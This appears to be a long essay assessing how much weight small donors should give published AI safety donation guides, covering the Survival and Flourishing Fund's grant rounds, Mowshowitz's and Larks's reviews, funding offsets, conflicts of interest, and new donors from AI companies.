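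The most productive argument concerned ALLFED, which studies how to feed people after catastrophes such as nuclear war. Mowshowitz reported a complaint that ALLFED had averaged several estimates of the yearly risk of nuclear war without allowing for the fact that each peaceful year is evidence of a lower risk. A commenter explained why this matters. Suppose somebody thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1%. The average is 10.5%, and ten years at that rate would give a 67% chance of war. But that person should put the chance over the decade at about 49%, because in the safer case war remains unlikely even after ten years. (The commenter wrote 45%, owing to a misplaced bracket.)

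ALLFED at first denied making a mistake and defended the study behind its figures. It later revised its model and lowered its estimate of the risk, though it still found its work competitive with AI safety. A private evaluation could have led to the same correction, but other donors would not have seen the argument.

Mowshowitz thought the AI Objectives Institute wanted to use AI to impose its politics, and he would not link to it because he didn't want to draw attention to a project he considered harmful. A reader complained of having to spend several minutes finding out what the group was. One of the group's co-founders denied having such an agenda and offered to talk, and Mowshowitz agreed to a call. He also said he would have left out the group's name if nobody had funded it. The reader pointed out that omitting the name would keep useful scepticism from other donors.

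### More good applicants than money

In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Mowshowitz (2024) reported that the round he returned to had more than twice as many applications as the 2021 round, and that they were consistently better. He had well over 100 to evaluate in about as much time as before, and something like $1 million to direct. Speculation grants had filtered out many weak applications, and nearly everyone wanted to expand.

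Many applicants were also doing what Mowshowitz had said would work. They asked for far more than they had ever spent, and told neat stories that connected them to credible people. Many would have asked for more anyway because the field was growing quickly. Mowshowitz still took some responsibility, but he did not regret publishing. He went through the applications again to reward modest requests and mark down inflated ones.

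SFF had also fixed part of the problem. Recommenders could now, for example, value the first $100,000 for a charity very highly and anything above it at almost nothing. Mowshowitz guessed that asking for more money still helped slightly on average, though it backfired with at least one recommender.

With so many good options, he looked for groups that would have trouble raising money elsewhere. He admired METR, but so did many other funders, and its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's. He therefore put a low value on large grants to METR and a higher value on a small grant to show support. This is the fungibility argument from a funder's side, and it means readers can't judge a group's quality by the size of its SFF grant.

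### The Big Nonprofits Post

In 2021 Mowshowitz wrote mainly about the grant process. By 2024 there were good organisations that SFF could not fully fund, so he wrote *The Big Nonprofits Post* (Mowshowitz, 2024), a separate guide for outside donors. He expanded it a year later, when he found even more strong applicants.

*The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (Mowshowitz, 2025) groups organisations by the kind of work they do, without ranking them within each group. Each entry names a leader, partly to help donors tell apart the many organisations with similar names, and gives two ratings.

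| Rating | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Positive, but do more research | Positive, with some doubt | At least a good pick |
| Funding needed | Under about $250,000 | About $250,000 to $2 million | Could probably use over $2 million |

The ratings for confidence and funding need are independent. Mowshowitz had high confidence in the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, but wrote that it needed no money at the time because private donors and SFF had already provided enough. A reader who looked only at the confidence rating might have given to it anyway. The ratings also go out of date quickly, and he advised anyone making a large gift to ask the organisation first.

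Mowshowitz repeatedly told readers not to borrow his theory of impact, his view of which actions make things better. Anyone who thinks a group campaigns for bad policy should not fund it, even if Mowshowitz rates it highly. His own priorities affected the list in ways that are easy to miss. In both 2024 and 2025, he gave training programmes low priority within SFF, partly because he expected other recommenders to support them. He thought groups that pass donations on to other projects were the wrong choice for SFF but reasonable for a small donor who doesn't want to do much research.

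He thought the best donations usually come from local knowledge. If a well-known organisation has an excellent case but still lacks money, other funders may have looked at it and found a problem. If a donor knows a talented person no funder has heard of, that obscurity is a better explanation for the lack of funding. Ngo's gifts to researchers he talks with follow this logic. It is also a reason to be wary of Mowshowitz's own list, which is mostly groups that funders already know, though less so in a year when SFF doesn't have enough money for all its good applicants.

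He also advised donors not to think only about what the next dollar would do. If donors fund only work that would otherwise stop, an organisation can raise more by putting its best project at risk, while one that protects its core work loses out. This advice seems to conflict with his decision to save SFF's money for groups that others would overlook. Donors can follow both if they use marginal value to choose between good groups without punishing a group for having reserves, but he did not explain where to draw that line.

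Mowshowitz's warning about becoming a fundraising target applies mainly to rich donors, including AI company employees who can now sell shares. According to Mowshowitz, Tallinn created SFF largely so he could honestly tell people his donations were out of his hands, and stop wondering whether every conversation was a pitch. His donations were a little less out of his hands in 2025, when he had the power to adjust the results. Someone giving $500 a year doesn't have this problem, and Mowshowitz told small donors to do only as much research as the amount justifies.

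### Secrecy, silence and haste

SFF promises applicants that it won't share their materials beyond its advisers, evaluators and possible funders without permission. A recommender may publish their own valuations but must respect applicants' privacy and hide the identity of any colleague who wants to stay anonymous. Mowshowitz protected applicants' privacy by including organisations that had not applied, so a group's presence on his list does not show that it applied. He also offered to remove any organisation that asked, for any reason.

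The absence of negative verdicts is a bigger loss. In 2021 Mowshowitz said openly that he had first suspected Ought, one of Larks's choices in 2019, of doing harm, because he expected its research tools to help people produce shallow papers faster. He later learned that he had misunderstood its purpose, and ended up mildly positive but still confused. A donor could learn a lot from a passage like that, including how much to trust the conclusion. His later guides are deliberately positive, and they leave out any organisation that he thinks would waste extra money.

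But an organisation may also be missing because it asked to be left out, because Mowshowitz had never heard of it, or because he ran out of time, so its absence is very weak evidence against it. His policy is kinder to charities and spares him the endless arguments he dreaded in 2021. It also means that donors can use his list to find candidates, but not to settle doubts about a group that isn't on it.

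The shortage of time affects everything on the list. In 2021 some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants after very little investigation. Mowshowitz lost his notes on a science-funding proposal called PrivateARPA and worried that he had wrongly rejected it on other people's impressions. In 2024 he read most applications once and decided quickly that they had little chance. He usually spent no more than an hour on the phone even with the applicants he favoured. For the 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund required recommenders only to skim each eligible application.

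Mowshowitz told readers to assume that he had not given any group on the list the attention it deserved unless he already knew it. He was most confident when somebody he trusted vouched for a project or when he could verify an impressive achievement himself. He admitted that this favours insiders and that he had not fully corrected for it. A "low" confidence rating can mean either that he had real doubts or that he never had time to resolve them.

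Other recommenders could fill some of the gaps, but few have written about their rounds. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) named six of that year's twelve recommenders, including Benjamin Todd, who also wrote a post for donors, and the blogger Scott Alexander. In 2025, nine of the twelve agreed to be named.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has published its own list for outside donors, *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025). To make it, staff reran the software with the recommenders' existing valuations and a bigger budget. METR would have received an extra $220,000 if the budget had been $5 million larger, or an extra $1.21 million if it had been $15 million larger. The list draws on every recommender, so it is a useful check on one man's preferences, but it gives no reasons for the amounts.

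### Balsa Research and Lightcone

Mowshowitz put his own organisation, Balsa Research, at the top of the 2025 guide. Balsa works mainly on repealing the Jones Act, a century-old American law that restricts shipping between domestic ports. He placed it under the heading "Organizations that Are Literally Me", joked that he makes the rules, and told uninterested readers to skip the section. He wrote that he did not plan to take pay from Balsa unless donations grew much larger. He listed his own blog second and said it needed no money.

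His conflict of interest over Balsa was obvious, but he gave it the same "high" confidence rating as organisations he had judged from a distance, and readers should ignore that rating. The conflict over Lightcone is harder to discount because Lightcone was his top recommendation in any category. He disclosed that he sits on the board of its former parent organisation, publishes on its website and has long known everyone involved. His ties had barred him from funding Lightcone in the 2021 grant round, but in his own guide he only had to disclose them.

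Mowshowitz did not have time to update the guide in 2026, so there was no new edition. Instead, *Giving Tuesday* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published on 1 December, reprinted Balsa's fundraising letter ahead of a shorter update on his other philanthropic work and top picks. Balsa usually raises about $100,000 a year and was now asking for $650,000. Its letter quotes Dylan Matthews of Coefficient Giving, who estimated that by Coefficient's standards it would be worth paying $1.7 million for a 1% chance of repealing the Jones Act ten years early. By that estimate, the $650,000 would be well spent if it raised the chance by about 0.4 percentage points. Matthews's estimate supports funding work on the Jones Act in general, but a donor would need someone other than Mowshowitz to judge whether Balsa can raise the chance that much.

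## How much weight a small donor should give a writeup

Larks wrote his reviews for six years without finding out how many people they helped. He said afterwards that they took a huge amount of somewhat painful work and got plenty of upvotes, but so did posts that took far less effort. When someone asked whether donors had used them to make decisions, he said some had told him so, sometimes years later, but generally "without quantification of the impact". The highlight was probably a mention by Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, though Larks knew of nothing Suleyman had done because of it.

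### Evidence that readers acted

Public comments add a little evidence. One reader of the 2020 review, who was already leaning towards giving to the LTFF, wrote that it had moved them further that way. Another had found it useful when a matching campaign started and they needed to assess more organisations quickly. Neither mentioned an amount.

The best single piece of evidence is Richard Ngo's comment on a post by Benjamin Todd, who had been a recommender in SFF's 2024 round. *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* (Todd, 2024), published that December, listed gaps that the largest funder was leaving open. Eight days later, Ngo commented that the post had persuaded him to sell $200,000 more of his OpenAI shares than he otherwise would have, so that he could donate quickly. The comment is good evidence because Ngo gave a figure, compared it with what he would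 have done anyway, and wrote while the decision was fresh. But of the eight gifts he later listed, only the $100,000 to Lightcone went to an organisation that Todd had named, so the post seems to have affected how much Ngo gave more than where he gave it.

In a smaller case, a reader replied to *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (Dickens, 2025) that Dickens's posts had inspired a large part of the almost $30,000 they had given over the past year. About 70% had gone to AI policy groups, mainly Palisade Research, which demonstrates what AI systems can do as attackers. The reader wasn't sure where the money would have gone otherwise.

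The only systematic figures come from the EA Forum's giving season, when charities post about what they would do with more money and users vote on how to divide a shared pot. The figures cover every cause, so they are limited evidence about AI safety in particular. According to *Winners in the Forum's Donation Election 2023*, 184 of about 340 voters said the season had not changed their donation priorities, 94 said it had changed them a bit, and 16 reported a noticeable or total change. Voters whose priorities had changed tended to give MIRI fewer points than other voters.

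Estimates of the money raised are even less certain. *All Forum events I've been involved in*, a review by a member of the Forum's staff, estimates that participating charities indirectly raised $74,000 to $85,000 in 2024, and calls this a likely underestimate because some large charities' data were missing. A colleague's model for 2023 gave a range of $23,500 to $1.24 million. *Donation Election 2025 Winners* (Tremlett, 2025) reported two animal welfare winners and a malaria charity, so none of that year's pot went to AI safety.

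Holly Elmore runs PauseAI US, which organises protests against frontier AI development. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, she wrote that she had spent a great deal of time answering demanding questions for the election. She said this was worth her time financially because some donors who read the discussion gave separately as a result, but the return wasn't high.

Nobody appears to have surveyed the readers of an AI safety writeup, and no charity seems to have published figures that trace its gifts to one. Animal Charity Evaluators surveys its donors, and in one year 92% of respondents had used its recommendations, but the organisation pointed out that the people who respond are likely to be those it has influenced. An AI safety survey would have the same flaw, though it would still be better evidence than a handful of thank-you notes. Those notes show that writeups sometimes change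 where people give, but not that the money did more good as a result.

### Larks's case against his own reviews

In *Larks's Quick takes*, Larks (2022) announced in August that he would stop writing his reviews. He was busy, he had many conflicts of interest, and he no longer needed the reviews to keep him involved in the community. He also didn't think a comparison like his helped small donors much now that large donors had put so much money into the field. He saw three options for a small donor. If they supported a large organisation that the big funders also supported, their gift would be offset almost completely. If they supported a large organisation that those funders had rejected, they were probably wrong. The third option was a small organisation that the funders had never heard of, but Larks had probably never heard of it either.

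Suppose a research lab needs $1 million for next year. Other donors have given it $200,000, and a large funder has promised to pay whatever is missing, which is $800,000. Someone then reads a glowing writeup and sends the lab $10,000. The funder now pays $790,000 and has $10,000 left for something else. The lab still has $1 million, so the gift has been completely offset. If the funder had instead promised to match everyone else's gifts dollar for dollar, the same $10,000 would have brought the lab $20,000.

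Both kinds of funder exist. In 2025, SFF matched donations to MIRI up to $1.3 million and to Palisade up to $900,000, as Dickens told his readers. A donor can often learn the rule by asking the organisation, but can't infer it from the organisation's reputation.

Even complete offsetting doesn't waste the gift. *Risk-neutral donors should plan to make bets at the margin*, whose author disclosed consulting for Open Philanthropy, argues that small donors who accept offsetting can do at least as well as the large funder, because the money they free up goes to whatever the funder supports next. They might do better through a donor lottery. If ten people put in $5,000 each and a random draw picks one of them to direct the whole $50,000, the winner has a good reason to spend weeks on research and the others can skip it. Larks wrote that a donor choosing among well-supported organisations could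 probably pick any of them. Given his argument, it makes sense to keep giving but not to spend long comparing such groups.

It also assumed that the funders would keep giving. Larks named two, Open Philanthropy and FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was giving large sums to the field. FTX collapsed less than three months later, so a gift that looked redundant in August could have been badly needed by the end of the year.

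Todd's post is the best reply about organisations that large funders turn down. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, provided more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, with advice from Open Philanthropy. Todd listed work that Good Ventures had stopped funding or was not fully funding, much of it for reasons that had little to do with quality.

| Why Good Ventures was not paying in full | Todd's examples | Evidence against the organisation |
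|---|---|---|
| It had withdrawn from that type of work | Republican-leaning think tanks, digital sentience, LessWrong, high school outreach | Weak |
| Foundations may not contribute | Political campaigns | None |
| The recipient wants to avoid looking American-influenced | Think tanks outside the United States | None |
| Open Philanthropy was short of staff | Technical groups such as FAR AI, new groups needing under $250,000 | Weak |
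| Open Philanthropy judged it below its bar | Most mathematical work on the theory of agents | Real, though fallible |

Todd guessed that groups in these categories could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimated that they had faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher in SFF's round. He didn't show how he got these figures, but he had just read the applications. Nuño Sempere, a researcher and forecaster, had complained that Todd's earlier case for small donors offered little evidence of excellent organisations that existing philanthropists would leave short of money. The 2024 post addresses that complaint fairly well by naming such organisations.

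Larks's warning still holds for organisations that experts examined and found lacking, provided the donor wants what the experts want. Dickens has different aims. He is trying to bring about a global ban on superintelligent AI until somebody proves it safe, and he thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. When he planned to give $40,000 to PauseAI US, its lack of support from grantmakers was one of his reasons. Readers can reasonably ignore the funders' verdict if they share Dickens's aims, but otherwise they should ignore his verdict.

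Larks worked from published papers, so he was right that he couldn't help with organisations nobody had heard of, though insiders such as Todd, Mowshowitz and Ngo could. Todd suggested that small donors act as "angel donors", finding new projects early and passing the good ones on to a large funder. The LTFF used to do much of this. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps* describes it as one of the biggest funders of early-stage technical researchers outside universities, so its closure makes the role more valuable. The writeups that help most with obscure projects rely on private knowledge, so they are also the hardest for a stranger to check.

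### Where a small gift has an advantage

American law limits how much one person can give to a candidate or to some political committees. Dickens spoke to someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a well-funded advocacy group, who thought its best donation opportunities depended on small donors because of these caps. A billionaire who has already given the legal maximum can't replace a small donor's gift, although other people of ordinary means can. *Stop donating to AI safety research* urges donors to move from research charities to political advocacy even though they lose the tax deduction. Larks didn't think the advocacy was good, and the advice only suits donors who do.

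Todd also valued independence. He thought it extreme that organisations often got 80% of their money from one donor, and he believed other donors could do somewhat more good per dollar than Good Ventures by reducing that reliance. Coefficient Giving now makes a similar case in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (October 2025), which invites others to back work that Good Ventures is not well placed to support. A single small donor adds little to an organisation's independence, since $1,000 is only 0.05% of a $2 million budget. A few hundred such donors would make a difference, as would one person giving $200,000.

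Sempere replied to Larks that small donors were no longer the readers who mattered. He thought a review could now do the most good by changing the minds of Open Philanthropy and FTX, and suggested that Larks get a research assistant. Ozzie Gooen, who builds research tools, agreed that the reviews might be more valuable than ever because people were making more decisions, though Larks's time was more valuable too. The sums involved support Sempere's view. If a writeup improved the use of 0.1% of the $1 billion that Coefficient planned for 2026, it would affect $1 million, more than four times the gifts that Ngo and Dickens's reader described. But there is no public example of a large funder changing a grant because of a writeup.

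### Copying, polish and unpaid work

Readers may copy a writer they like, which Larks used his cipher to discourage and Mowshowitz warned against. Copying is often sensible for somebody with $300 and an hour to spare, but several writeups can look like independent confirmation when they are not. Todd and Mowshowitz both praised METR, but they were recommenders in the same SFF round and probably read the same application. Dickens, who trusts SFF more than other grantmakers, took Palisade's place on an SFF list as a sign that the group could use more money. If all three writeups favored the same group, they might all reflect SFF's opinion.

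Good self-presentation also helps organisations raise money. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, was one of the three winners of the Forum's 2023 election, and many voters cited its funding appeal. The appeal may have deserved the attention, since it explained what extra money would buy. People from the Tarbell Center and Manifund invited donations in the comments on Todd's post.

Careful writers can unintentionally favour work that is easy to observe. In the abstract, Dickens preferred political advocacy to protests, but most evidence about advocacy comes from the people doing it, and he didn't trust them to assess themselves honestly. Protests were easier to judge, which helped PauseAI US. To his credit, he kept Palisade among his favourites even though it hadn't answered his emails about fundraising.

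Most writeups are unpaid, so they stop when the writer gets tired or busy, as Larks's and Mowshowitz's did. Austin Chen of Manifund offered to pay Larks a bounty for his past work or commission reviews for 2022 and 2023, but no such reviews followed. Payment would help with the workload, but it would also create another possible conflict of interest, since Manifund itself raises money for AI safety projects.

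Writers seldom go back to check their old picks, partly because results take so long to appear. *GiveWell for AI safety* mentions long feedback loops and the risk of serious harm among the reasons these charities are hard to evaluate. Dickens is a partial exception. A year after giving to PauseAI US, he reported that its protests had produced no big visible effects, which he had expected but still counted slightly against it. He also looked for research on protests and found better evidence than he expected, though it concerned nationwide protests rather than small ones. He admitted that he had underrated Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch group that places articles about AI risk in the press. These follow-ups show that he notices when he is wrong, though they don't prove that his money did any good.

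### New donors from AI companies

Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 could bring in far more money than any of these writers had to consider. Canelakes (2026) reported in *'Voluntary, revocable'* that about half the company's staff take part in its donation programme. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that longer-serving employees pledge, and one for every share that newer staff pledge. One estimate put the employees' pledges at $23 billion and the company's match at roughly $53 billion. The founders' larger pledges are not legally binding. Much of the employees' money will pass through donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants but have no annual payout requirement, so charities could wait years for it.

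If the money does arrive, popular organisations will have more donors to fill their funding gaps, and a small gift to them will matter less. It probably won't spread evenly. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicted in March that groups doing evaluations, alignment research and moderate policy work would benefit, while PauseAI and MIRI would see little. Some groups also turn such money down. METR's ban on money from AI companies covers their executives, and the Tarbell Center, which publishes Transformer, was refusing personal gifts from employees of frontier AI companies. For a small donor who has no such ties and likes their work, these groups look like better choices than they did before the listing.

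The new donors could also become the most important readers. Many are busy, and David Callahan, a philanthropy journalist quoted in Transformer, thought the number of options might paralyse them. Coefficient advises people giving more than $250,000 a year. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, but Pollard also quotes him as saying he doesn't expect it to play "an overwhelmingly dominant role". An engineer with $100,000 to give falls below Coefficient's threshold, and so has good reason to read Todd or Dickens. Ngo was an early example of how a donation post can affect a reader with AI shares.

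Conflicts of interest will get harder to see. A commenter on Dickens's post asked how to trust opinions about AI from people whose savings depend on AI stocks, and admitted to sometimes rooting for the market too. A writer who owns Anthropic shares may sincerely believe that campaigns to halt AI development are a waste of money, but readers should still know about the shares.

### How to read a writeup

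The steps below suit a gift of a few thousand dollars. Someone giving $100 can stop after the second.

1. Look at the date. Ignore funding figures more than a few months old, and ask the organisation what it would do with more money now.
2. Find out what the writer is trying to achieve. If you don't want a ban on superintelligence, Dickens's ranking is of little use to you, however careful his research.
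3. Look for ties to the recipients, including jobs, friendships and shares in AI companies. Where there is a close tie, keep the facts and ignore the rating.
4. Ask why a large funder hasn't already paid. A legal cap, a withdrawal from the whole area or a group's youth is a good answer. If the writer gives no answer, assume that your gift may be offset or that somebody looked and said no.
5. Check one fact that the recommendation depends on. Dickens wrote that PauseAI US had no support from grantmakers, but Elmore has said that the Future of Life Institute funds it. The two statements may refer to different times, and an email to PauseAI US would settle it.
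6. Look for a critic, or at least for someone who learned about the organisation in a different way.
7. See whether the writer has gone back over earlier picks. If they never admit a mistake, use their list to find candidates and make the choice yourself.
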